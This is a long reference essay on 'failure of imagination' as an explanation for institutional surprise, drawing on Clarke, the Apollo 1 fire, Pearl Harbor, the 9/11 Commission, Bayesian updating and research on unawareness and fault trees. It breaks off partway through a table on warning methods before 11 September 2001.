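# Failure of imagination as a cause of institutional unpreparedness for transformative technology

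## What "failure of imagination" means

"Failure of imagination" is an explanation that inquiries, historians and journalists give when an institution turns out to be unprepared for something it had good reason to expect. They have applied it to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to many inventions, including the aeroplane, the tank and the telephone. Officials watched these inventions work, sometimes for decades, and many still did not prepare for what they would become. The usual explanation is that those officials could see the machine but could not picture an army or an economy rearranged around it.

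"Failure of imagination" is sometimes the right explanation, but it is easy to give, because after any surprise somebody can claim that nobody imagined it. An institution may not have thought of the danger, may have been watching for it but lacked a crucial report, or may have known about it and spent the money elsewhere. More imagination would help only in the first case. The phrase is used loosely partly because its meaning shifted a good deal in about forty years.

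### Clarke's two failures

The best-known definition comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book about the limits of technology. Clarke wanted to know why eminent scientists so often declare something impossible shortly before someone does it. He attributed this to two faults and devoted a chapter to each.

Clarke called the first a failure of nerve, in which the expert has the facts but refuses the conclusion. His example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when Cayley, Stringfellow, Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. Clarke treats this as a kind of cowardice more than an intellectual fault.

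A failure of imagination, in Clarke's 1962 sense, happens when an expert has marshalled all the available facts correctly, but the vital facts are still undiscovered and the expert does not admit that they might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never learn what they were made of. Astronomers later used the spectroscope to determine the chemical composition of stars from their light. Clarke writes that within half a century of Comte's death, almost the whole of astronomy was astrophysics.

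Clarke does not blame Comte for failing to think of the spectroscope, since "no one could have imagined it". Comte's error was to say "never", mistaking a limit of the instruments of his day for a limit on knowledge. Clarke therefore calls failure of imagination "less blameworthy" than failure of nerve. His remedy is an open mind, though he concedes that a completely open mind would be an empty one.

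This definition explains little about why institutions are unprepared. A war ministry that accepts that unknown discoveries may exist still does not know what to buy. The definition also does not fit technologies that officials had already seen, because the vital fact was already available to them.

Clarke used the phrase more widely a few years later. In a talk about the year 2001, which the California Institute of Technology printed around 1970, he told a story about the chief engineer of the British Post Office. A parliamentary commission asked the engineer whether the telephone had any application in England. He replied that the Americans needed it but the British did not, because "We have plenty of messenger boys." Clarke calls this a failure of imagination, although nothing relevant was undiscovered. The telephone existed and the engineer knew what it did, but he did not see that it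 could be more than a substitute for a messenger boy, let alone that it would change business and social life. Clarke tells a similar story about early motor cars. Sceptics granted that the engines would become reliable, but they still thought the car had little future because there were no roads outside the cities, and they did not imagine that this would change.

Clarke tells both stories for comedy and cites no source for either, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence of how often it happens. But this second, looser sense is the useful one for institutions. The 1962 text also kept circulating through Alvin Toffler's anthology *The Futurists* (1972), which reprinted "Hazards of Prophecy", the title that Clarke's two chapters share.

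### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire inside an Apollo command module killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal at Cape Kennedy. Writers on risk often use the phrase "failure of imagination" to describe this accident and credit it to Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board that investigated the fire. In the television drama *From the Earth to the Moon* (1998), his character says it to a Senate committee.

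Borman did testify to the Senate, on 11 April 1967, but he did not use the phrase "failure of imagination" there. In the transcript, published by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences as *Apollo Accident* (1967), he says that "none of us were fully aware of the hazard" of combining pure oxygen, large amounts of combustible material and a likely source of ignition. When Senator Percy asked him to name the main deficiencies, he began with the fact that nobody had classified the test as hazardous. He called this "a failure in the procedures and in management", which is something an organisation can fix. Borman had also appeared before a House committee the day before, so the Senate transcript alone cannot prove that he never used the famous phrase in Congress. Without a source from 1967, though, the line is best read as a later dramatisation.

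The idea behind the phrase does appear in the hearing. Senator Cannon asked whether nobody had envisioned a fire. George White, who directed reliability and quality in the Apollo programme office, answered, "Not exactly that, although the end result turned out to be that, yes."

NASA had thought about fire in orbit. Borman had taken part in an extensive study of it before his Gemini 7 flight, and crews had a procedure, which was to vent the cabin to the vacuum outside. That procedure was useless on the ground. On the pad, the cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure, and the inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure from the fire held it shut. "We did not consider this problem sufficiently for test on the ground," Borman told the U.S. Senate.

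The safety rules had the same gap. Floyd Thompson, the board's chairman, explained that whether a test was classed as hazardous depended on the presence of hypergolic fuels, which ignite on contact with each other. This test involved no fuel, so it was not classed as hazardous, and no fire, rescue or medical team stood by. An earlier test of the same spacecraft had been classed as hazardous only because it took place in a vacuum chamber. The people who wrote the rules had not thought of a cabin full of oxygen and nylon netting as a source of danger.

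The knowledge needed to fill that gap was in print. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a history of the accident, describes warnings published before 1967, including a 1964 warning by a writer named Hendel about the risk of a pure-oxygen fire on the launching pad. But more than 3,000 hours of testing in pure oxygen, by Borman's count, had made people comfortable with it. *Time*'s *Space: Blind Spot* quoted J. Leland Atwood, president of the contractor North American Aviation, as saying that danger in such a test would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension". Atwood had an obvious interest in saying so, since it is easier to tell an inquiry that you didn't foresee a danger than that you knew about it and went ahead.

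According to an account that NASA publishes, the only reason anyone gave the congressional committee was that officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. If so, they had considered a fire and wrongly concluded that one could not start. But that mistake does not seem to explain enough. NASA was also trying to keep sparks out of the cabin in orbit, yet it prepared a fire procedure for orbit and none for the pad. The difference seems to have arisen more because nobody had pictured a fire on the pad than because officials trusted the wiring.

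### The 9/11 Commission

The phrase gained official standing in 2004 with the report of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The report's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* identifies failures "in imagination, policy, capabilities, and management".

The Commission used the phrase to criticize government procedure, whereas Clarke had used it to describe what a single scientist, such as Comte, is unwilling to admit is possible. Terrorists had already used trucks and a boat as suicide weapons, and several American agencies had discussed hijacked aircraft as weapons before 2001. The Commission writes that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". Most of the necessary facts were available, but the Commission complains that the government had no routine for testing an idea that a few people had had, watching for it and acting on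 it.

The change affects how much blame is deserved. Clarke could be lenient with Comte because nobody in 1835 could have known better. An inquiry has no such reason for leniency when the facts were already in the files, but "failure of imagination" still sounds lenient. It suggests that the institution lacked genius, when it may have lacked analysts, money or attention. Anyone who reads the phrase in an official report should check which of these the evidence supports.

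### Definitions and five questions

A failure of imagination occurs when the people in a position to prepare for a possibility never consider it, or dismiss it because it is unfamiliar, even though the available facts would have allowed them to take it seriously. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of dismissal as confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. Comte's error does not qualify, because the facts available to him would not have allowed him to take the possibility seriously. Not every wrong forecast qualifies either, since a planner who examines a strange possibility, finds the evidence thin and bets against it may have made a reasonable bet.

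In an information failure, the institution has the right possibility in mind but lacks the facts, or the facts do not reach the people who need them. For example, at the Apollo hearing, White told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that engineers had not given adequate drawings and requirements to the people who built the wiring. Inspectors were right to look for bad wiring, but they had to judge it by their own sense of accepted practice.

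In a failure to act, by contrast, people conceive of the danger, weigh it and have evidence for it, but still do not prepare. The spacecraft's coolant was combustible and leaked from soldered joints so often that the board called the problem chronic. Yet Thompson told the U.S. Senate that the board had found no redesign of the joints under way. Even this example is arguable, because the programme office considered the joints acceptable and had sent a whole environmental control unit back to the contractor over a leak of about five drops.

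A transformative technology changes how people carry out a whole activity, such as war or research, rather than just improving one tool. The Post Office engineer assessed the telephone as a better tool for an existing job, so his answer was sensible on its own terms but badly wrong. Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how it will fight, and it shapes the force's training, equipment and plans. Like the hazard criteria for the launch pad, doctrine can contain an assumption about the source of danger, and people can then follow the manual conscientiously without ever noticing that assumption.

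Five questions help to sort a case:

1. Did anyone with the power to prepare conceive of the possibility?
2. Did they give it weight?
3. Did the institution look for signs of it?
4. Did the facts reach those who decided?
5. Did action follow?

This sorting is the reference's own, not Clarke's or the Commission's. A "no" to either of the first two questions points to an imagination failure, provided the facts of the time would have supported a "yes". A "no" to the fourth points to an information failure, and a "no" to the fifth, after four "yes" answers, points to a failure to act. A "no" to the third can have several causes. People may not look because they never took the danger seriously, which is also an imagination failure. They may look but have no means of finding out. Or they may take the danger seriously and have the means, but give nobody the job.

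The fifth question also needs care, because inability to act can look like neglect. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of the automatic computer in the early nineteenth century and spent much of his fortune trying to build one. According to Clarke, the precision engineering he needed did not yet exist, so his lack of success cannot reasonably be called a failure to act.

The questions give a fairly definite result for a fire on the launch pad. Hendel had conceived of one in 1964, but the people who ran the test had conceived of fire only in orbit, and their answer is the one that counts. The hazard criteria gave a launch-pad fire no weight. Thompson testified that until the accident, NASA's knowledge of how cabin materials burned rested largely on laboratory tests of small samples. Engineers built and burned a full-scale mock-up only afterwards. The testimony leaves unclear whether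 the published warnings reached the people who wrote the test rules. If they did not, part of the case belongs under information. The answers are different for the wiring and the coolant joints, although all three problems were in the same spacecraft on the same evening.

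## How a missing possibility differs from missing information

Information changes how likely people think something is, but only if they are already considering it. Suppose a general expects the enemy to land on either a northern or a southern beach. A report of ships moving north helps him because it makes the northern landing seem more likely. But if the enemy plans to drop paratroopers inland and the general has not thought of that, the report can only shift his confidence from one beach to the other.

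A report can also suggest a new possibility. News that the enemy is training parachutists might make the general think of an airborne attack for the first time, and the same news would then count as evidence for it. But a general who considers only beach landings may decide that the parachutists are reserves.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Call the danger D and the evidence E. The prior, P(D), is the probability that someone gives the danger before seeing the evidence. The probability afterwards is:

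P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(E given D) × P(D) + P(E given not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose a planner gives a surprise attack a prior probability of 0.001. A report then arrives that had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if an attack is coming and a 0.5 per cent chance if not, so it is 100 times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' theorem, the planner should now put the probability of an attack at (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999), or about 9 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to about 91 per cent.

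If the planner's prior probability of the danger is zero, Bayes' rule gives an updated probability of zero whatever the report contains. Even evidence a million times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would make no difference. A tiny prior is not much better in practice. If the planner starts at one in a million, a report a hundred times more likely if the danger is real raises the probability to only about one in ten thousand, and the planner needs three such reports to reach even odds.

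The one exception is a report that none of the possibilities on the planner's list could produce. The bottom of the fraction is then zero too, so the rule gives no answer and the planner would have to rethink the list. This rarely happens, because people can almost always explain a strange report as a mistake, an exercise or a coincidence.

Planners can prepare for an unusual danger without believing it will happen. A planner who gives it one chance in a thousand can still raise that estimate if evidence points to the danger, and a 9 per cent chance of losing a fleet is enough to justify some precautions.

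### Unawareness in economics

Someone who has never thought of a danger has not assigned it any probability, not even zero, because assigning zero means considering the danger and ruling it out. Economists call this unawareness, and they study it partly because people cannot write a contract clause about an event that nobody has thought of.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. The example came from an economist, Hart, who had made this oversight with his own house. The man does not know that the regulations will stop him, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know, since the question has never crossed his mind.

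The usual economic model of knowledge starts with a list of all the states the world could be in. A person knows something if it is true in every state that he considers possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model has room for the man with the driveway, and they put three conditions on unawareness:

1. If he is unaware of something, he does not know it, and he does not know that he does not know it.
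2. He can never know that he is unaware of that particular thing.
3. If he is unaware of something, he is also unaware that he is unaware of it.

These harmless-looking conditions conflict with the common assumption that people know every tautology, meaning anything true in all the states on the list. Suppose the man is unaware of the regulations. By the second condition, the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of them" is true in every state, so it is a tautology and he must know it. But by the third condition he is unaware of his own unawareness, and by the first he therefore does not know that statement. The contradiction means that nobody in the model can be unaware of anything. Intuitively, this is because the model gives everyone the complete list of states from the start.

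Other theorists dispute how far this result goes. Fritz and Lederman, in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), separate three notions of awareness and argue that the standard model can handle at least two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, blames the assumption about tautologies and proposes a weaker one. This dispute is about how to repair the mathematics. Whoever is right, the man with the driveway has not thought about the city, so he has not bet that it will leave him alone.

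In a 2013 paper, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø set out "reverse Bayesianism", their theory of how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new possibility. The person should reduce all the old probabilities in proportion and give the difference to the new possibility. Suppose a planner gives a northern landing 60 per cent and a southern landing 40 per cent, then thinks of paratroops and gives them 10 per cent. The landings fall to 54 and 36 per cent, so the northern one is still one and a half times as likely as the southern. The theory does not specify how much probability the new possibility should get, and it cannot make anyone think of it.

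People who are unaware of a possibility behave differently from people who think it improbable. A homeowner who thinks a flood very unlikely may still buy insurance if it is cheap enough, whereas one who has never thought of floods will not look for insurance at any price. Unawareness is also hard to detect by asking, because the question itself raises the possibility. An official asked "How likely is a fire on the launch pad?" can give a low number whether or not he had thought of such a fire before.

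People can, however, know that their list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing from it, a situation Dekel and colleagues consider quite plausible. In principle, then, an institution could protect itself by reserving some probability, and some money, for an "other" category.

### The car that would not start

Experiments suggest that people are bad at judging how much probability to give "other" causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. Their diagram listed reasons a car might not start.

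*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and results again. One group of college students saw a full tree with six branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Two other groups saw trees with three of those branches missing. Every tree also had a branch labelled "All Other Problems", and the instructions said that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

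If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share into "other", but they moved only a little of it. The psychologists ran the same test on professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Number of people | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
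| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The right-hand column adds the missing branches to "other", using the estimates of people who saw the full tree. It therefore measures consistency, since nobody counted how often real cars failed for each reason. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. This result is more worrying for an institution, because an incomplete list of dangers can make the total danger look smaller.

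Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems slightly harsh. The students who saw the same shortened tree added about 6 percentage points to "other" when they should have added 39, while the mechanics added about 15 when they should have added 38. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not correct fully.

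Some of the effect might arise because students count a bad starter motor as a battery problem, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations against a third, availability, which is the tendency to judge a cause likely when examples come easily to mind and to neglect it when they don't. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguous categories could add to the problem.

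The missing branches were ordinary. Every mechanic knows that cars have ignition systems, but the list in front of him left them out. Institutional lists can also omit familiar possibilities. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the builders had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. Engineers could easily understand a cable fire once somebody mentioned it, but an analysis that treats the five systems as independent has no branch for a fire that damages them all.

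Experience can also narrow the possibilities people consider. The geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived on flood plains and found that recent floods set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Slovic and colleagues quote him on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". These residents had plenty of information, but only about floods of a familiar size.

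### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii and took it completely by surprise. The best-known account of how this happened, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), argues that the trouble was "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not a lack of information (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

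Wohlstetter defines a signal as evidence that points to an adversary's action or the intention behind it. Noise is irrelevant or inconsistent evidence that points in other directions. Officials in 1941 had to find the signals among the noise. Historians can pick them out easily because they know what happened, an advantage that psychologists have since measured in experiments on hindsight.

There were many signals before Pearl Harbor. *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1996), which summarises Wohlstetter's evidence, describes how American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages under the name MAGIC and had some success with the codes of Japanese agents in American ports. The Navy studied patterns in Japanese military radio traffic, the embassy in Tokyo sent good analysis, and newspaper correspondents predicted Japanese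 politics accurately. But earlier false alarms had dulled the response to later warnings, and the Japanese were hiding some signals and planting misleading ones.

Bayes' rule helps explain why so many signals gave little warning of the attack on Hawaii. Many of them showed that Japan was preparing for war, but Japan would have made much the same preparations whether or not it meant to attack Hawaii. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true does not change the probability of that hypothesis. A hundred more such messages could have convinced Washington that war was coming without giving it more reason to think Hawaii would be a target.

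In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling denied that the government had been inattentive. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," he wrote. "We just expected wrong" (quoted in SKMurphy, 2018). He argued that officials were so preoccupied with the obvious Japanese moves that they did not hedge against the one Japan chose.

Schelling thought that planners make this error in three steps. A contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable, so they see no need to consider it seriously. The reasoning is circular, since their inattention produces the low probability that then justifies more inattention. In Bayesian terms, they base their prior on how familiar the danger feels and stop looking for the evidence that could correct it.

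Schelling called the wider condition a "poverty of expectations", which he defined as "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". He attributed it to the planners' work rather than to stupidity. The planners whose opinions count also have to manage allies, budgets and rival services, and that work rewards focusing on a few vivid dangers that everyone can discuss. He also listed other causes of surprise, including vague responsibilities, procrastination, and watchmen who are afraid to wake a superior.

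Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya, as many American officials had predicted, and it attacked Hawaii as well. The officials' expectations were correct, but like the shortened fault tree, they left out one possibility or gave it too little weight.

### Torpedoes, shallow water and Taranto

People had very likely thought of an attack on Pearl Harbor before it happened, since British naval aircraft had shown the previous year what such an attack could do. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in its harbour at Taranto and put three battleships out of action, mainly with torpedoes.

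On 24 January 1941, US Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that a war with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base at Pearl Harbor. He was concerned partly because of recent successful air attacks on ships in harbour. He ranked bombing from the air as the greatest danger and torpedoes from the air second, ahead of sabotage. At the end of March, the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on the island was an air raid from carriers, possibly at dawn.

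The technical doubt was whether torpedoes dropped from aircraft would work in shallow water. A torpedo dropped this way first plunges well below its running depth, and in shallow water it may bury itself in the mud. On 15 February 1941, the office of Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, that a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water, and preferably 150. Pearl Harbor was no more than about 45 feet deep. The Navy did not put torpedo nets around the battleships, partly for this reason and partly because nets would obstruct a crowded harbour.

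Taranto did not disprove the assumption about depth as clearly as writers often claim. According to a further Navy letter of 13 June 1941, the British had dropped most of their torpedoes there in 13 to 15 fathoms (78 to 90 feet), and perhaps a few in 11 or 12 fathoms. Those depths were shallow by the standard of the February letter but much deeper than Pearl Harbor. The attack proved that a few carrier aircraft could cripple a fleet at anchor, but not that they could do so in 45 feet of water.

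The June letter is harder to excuse. It reported that American and British torpedoes had run well after initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet, and it advised commanders not to assume that any minimum depth would make a ship safe. But it weakened this warning by adding that an attack in 10 fathoms (60 feet) or more was much more likely. Kimmel received a copy, but the nets were not installed.

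The Japanese navy had fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins that limited the initial dive, and its pilots had practised low drops in shallow water. The Americans did not know this. The missing nets were partly an information failure, because a reliable report on the fins would probably have changed the decision. But after June the U.S. Navy also had its own written reason to distrust the depth limit, and it gave that reason little weight.

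The harbour's shallow water cannot fully explain the surprise. Bombs do not need deep water, and Knox had ranked bombing first among the threats. A commander who wrongly believed the harbour was too shallow for torpedoes still had good reason to search the sea for carriers.

### Noise, stereotypes or secrecy

Wohlstetter's explanation, that there was too much noise, is strongest on the ambiguity of the evidence. It doesn't explain why people paid more attention to some dangers than others. In Hawaii, the Army commander, Walter Short, worried more about sabotage than about an air raid, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. The sabotage reports were noise only because the real danger was elsewhere, and someone with a different expectation would have sorted the same material differently. Wohlstetter acknowledged this, writing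 that people tend to notice signals that support what they already expect.

The Philippines are a clearer example, because news of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft did. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the commanders there presumed that Japan could not attack them immediately. They knew that all six large Japanese carriers were at Hawaii. They also wrongly believed that the Zero, Japan's main naval fighter, could not fly to the Philippines from Formosa, now Taiwan, and more news about Pearl Harbor would not have corrected that mistake.

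A mistake like that might have come from ordinary missing information or from contempt. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article that the CIA has since declassified, Northridge blames a false stereotype of the Japanese. Many Americans believed that Japan could only copy Western weapons, that its factories made shoddy goods, and that its pilots had poor eyesight and slow reactions. Foreign officers who watched the war in China, however, had admired the Japanese army's skill in moving troops over difficult ground, the accuracy of its artillery and the power of its air force.

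If Northridge is right, this was a dismissive failure of imagination, since people discounted good evidence that was available. He also describes a military intelligence assessment from about the time of the attack that mentioned Japanese cruisers raiding ships near Panama but not Japanese surface ships approaching Hawaii. Martin and Bellinger had written their warning eight months earlier, so one office can evidently leave out a possibility that another has already written down.

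Northridge's evidence is still thin. He relies heavily on his own memories of the period, and prejudice among the general public does not prove that the Navy's planners shared it. Knox's letter suggests that some of the most senior people took Japanese naval aviation seriously. Northridge also tells of a university professor who, on 5 December, predicted an attack that weekend with a diversionary raid on Hawaii, using only newspapers and his knowledge of Asia. The story shows that the idea was available to an outsider, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew how many professors had predicted something else.

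The third explanation is that Washington kept vital intercepts from the commanders in Hawaii. On 24 September 1941, Tokyo instructed its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the message by 9 October, but nobody sent it to Kimmel or Short. Schelling compared such intelligence to a string of pearls too precious to wear. Each extra reader increased the risk that Japan would discover the codebreaking and change its codes.

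For Kimmel, this was an information failure. The "war warning" he received on 27 November listed the Philippines, the Thai and Malay coasts and Borneo as possible targets. He later argued that he would have acted if he had seen a Japanese map of his own anchorage. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Missing information is a much weaker explanation for Washington, where officials had the message and mostly took it for routine espionage or a way of shortening reports.

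### A test for other cases

The most useful question about a surprise is whether the institution would have decided differently with more facts of the kind it already had. If so, missing information was probably the cause, and better collection or wider sharing could have helped. If not, the problem lies in what people were looking for, how they weighed it, or what they were willing and able to do.

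After a "no", it helps to ask whether naming the possibility would have been enough, without any new facts. It might have been enough on the Apollo launch pad, because everything that made a fire there so dangerous was already in plain view. It was not enough at Pearl Harbor, because Knox and the air commanders in Hawaii had named the danger months before.

Whether more information would have helped depends on the decision and on who was making it. More facts about Japanese torpedoes might well have led the Navy to put nets around the battleships, but more decoded messages about Japan's plans for Southeast Asia would not have led commanders to send patrol aircraft north of Hawaii, where the carriers were. Even an officer who took the danger seriously could not have covered the whole ocean, since Martin and Bellinger had reported that they lacked the aircraft and crews to search in every direction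 each day. The commanders therefore had to weigh known dangers when choosing which part of the ocean to leave unwatched.

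## When the danger was imagined and little was done

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the hardest test of the claim that institutions are unprepared because they fail to imagine the danger. The inquiry that gave "failure of imagination" official standing as an explanation also collected the best evidence against it. Nineteen men working for al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist organisation, hijacked four airliners in the United States that morning. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

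### Why the Commission put imagination first

The 9/11 Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, said the attacks were "above all, a failure of imagination", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *9/11 Report Assails Failures*.

The Commission meant by this that leaders underestimated the threat. They knew al Qaeda was dangerous but did not understand how many people it might kill, or how soon.

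In its discussion of policy failures, the 9/11 Commission describes how little the government considered doing before the attacks. Officials under Presidents Clinton and Bush thought an invasion of Afghanistan, al Qaeda's sanctuary, was practically inconceivable, and they never formally discussed one. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed as many as 13 strike options but recommended none.

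In its discussion of capabilities, The 9/11 Commission Report describes a government that pursued al Qaeda with institutions left over from the Cold War. The CIA had little capacity for paramilitary operations, and NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, watched for threats from overseas.

The management failures were often mundane. In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo, "We are at war", and asked that no resources or people be spared. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, believed the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, since they were already doing all they could.

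The 9/11 Commission puts the failure of imagination first because it thinks this failure partly caused the weak policy. It reasons that Presidents Clinton and Bush were genuinely worried about al Qaeda, so stronger action in Afghanistan must have seemed out of proportion to the threat. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, 2001. The United States had made a far larger effort to contain Serbia in the 1990s than it made against al Qaeda before the attacks.

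Part of this argument is circular. The Commission infers from the slow pace of policy that leaders had not fully understood the danger, then uses their lack of understanding to explain the slow pace. But a president could understand the danger and still hesitate. In 1998 and 1999 Clinton was facing impeachment and preparing for a possible war with Serbia. Three times in those years the government had intelligence good enough to start planning a strike on bin Laden, and each time senior officials decided it was not good enough to justify the risks.

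Documents that officials wrote at the time are better evidence. A few months before the September 11 attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism as dealing with "catastrophic" terrorism. The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism before the attacks, a six-page update in 1997, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. On 4 September 2001 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism policy at the White House, complained to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that the government still had not decided whether al Qaeda was "a big deal". He wrote that, according to one school of thought, it was a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months.

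In the same note Clarke asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack that had killed "hundreds" of Americans. The Commission points out that even he did not write "thousands". This seems to be weaker evidence than the Commission suggests, because hundreds of deaths would have been several times the number of Americans al Qaeda had ever killed. Anyone who believed Clarke's figure already had a strong reason to act.

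### The hijackings that officials had imagined

A surprising number of people were familiar with the method of attack. In 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in a plot to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific, told the Philippine authorities that he and the plot's leader had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. Another the next month described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. The agencies could not corroborate either.

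That year Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base, but would need rules of engagement from the President and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

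The same problem arose on 11 September. Permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft reached NORAD's air defence sector 28 minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed, and nobody passed it on to the pilots. Lack of imagination cannot explain why the procedure was missing, because the exercise had exposed the gap three years earlier. But a working procedure might not have saved anyone, because the fighter pilots did not know where to go or which aircraft to intercept.

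The FAA's security intelligence office came closest to describing the actual plot. In August 1999 it summarised what the government knew about the danger of a hijacking by bin Laden's organisation and listed a few main scenarios, including a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts judged this unlikely and called it "an option of last resort". They reasoned that al Qaeda wanted to free prisoners, especially Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and that dead hijackers could not negotiate a release.

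This was a reasoned judgement with some evidence behind it. A briefing for President Clinton in December 1998 had reported bin Laden's involvement in planning a hijacking to free Abdel Rahman. But there was evidence against it. A national estimate in 1995 had warned that the terrorists who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 meant to kill many people, not to achieve a traditional political goal. In 1998 bin Laden publicly declared it a duty to kill Americans anywhere, and six months later al Qaeda's truck bombs at two American embassies in East Africa killed 224 people. The analysts had thought of the right attack but assumed the hijackers would bargain, like the ones they knew about.

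At NORAD too, someone planning an exercise suggested that it include a hijacked airliner from overseas crashing into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early, partly because it distracted from the main subject, a war in Korea, and partly because they thought it too unrealistic. Other NORAD exercises included hijackings, but according to *9-11*, a collection of notes on the training and war games of the period, these took place only on paper and did not prepare anyone for the real attack.

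Some of the people who thought hardest about the problem did so without prompting from the warning system. A trial lawyer at the Justice Department analysed the legal issues of shooting down a hijacked plane, apparently without being asked. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence warnings. By contrast, Vice President Al Gore's 1996 commission on aviation security consulted experts inside and outside government, and its report did not mention suicide hijackings.

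### The four-step method and the Moussaoui arrest

An idea in a lawyer's file or a cancelled exercise does not protect anyone until some office is responsible for following it up. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies spent decades developing methods for following up such ideas, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The Commission found that almost all of these methods shared four steps, and that before 2001 the government had taken none of them for an attack by aircraft.

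| Step | What happened before 11 September 2001 |
|---|---|
| Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon |
| Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities | The Center drew up no indicators for this kind of attack |
| Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible | The Center asked for no such collection, and nobody ordered any |
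| Adopt defences, or at least arrange an earlier warning | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts analysed defences against an aircraft under terrorist control |

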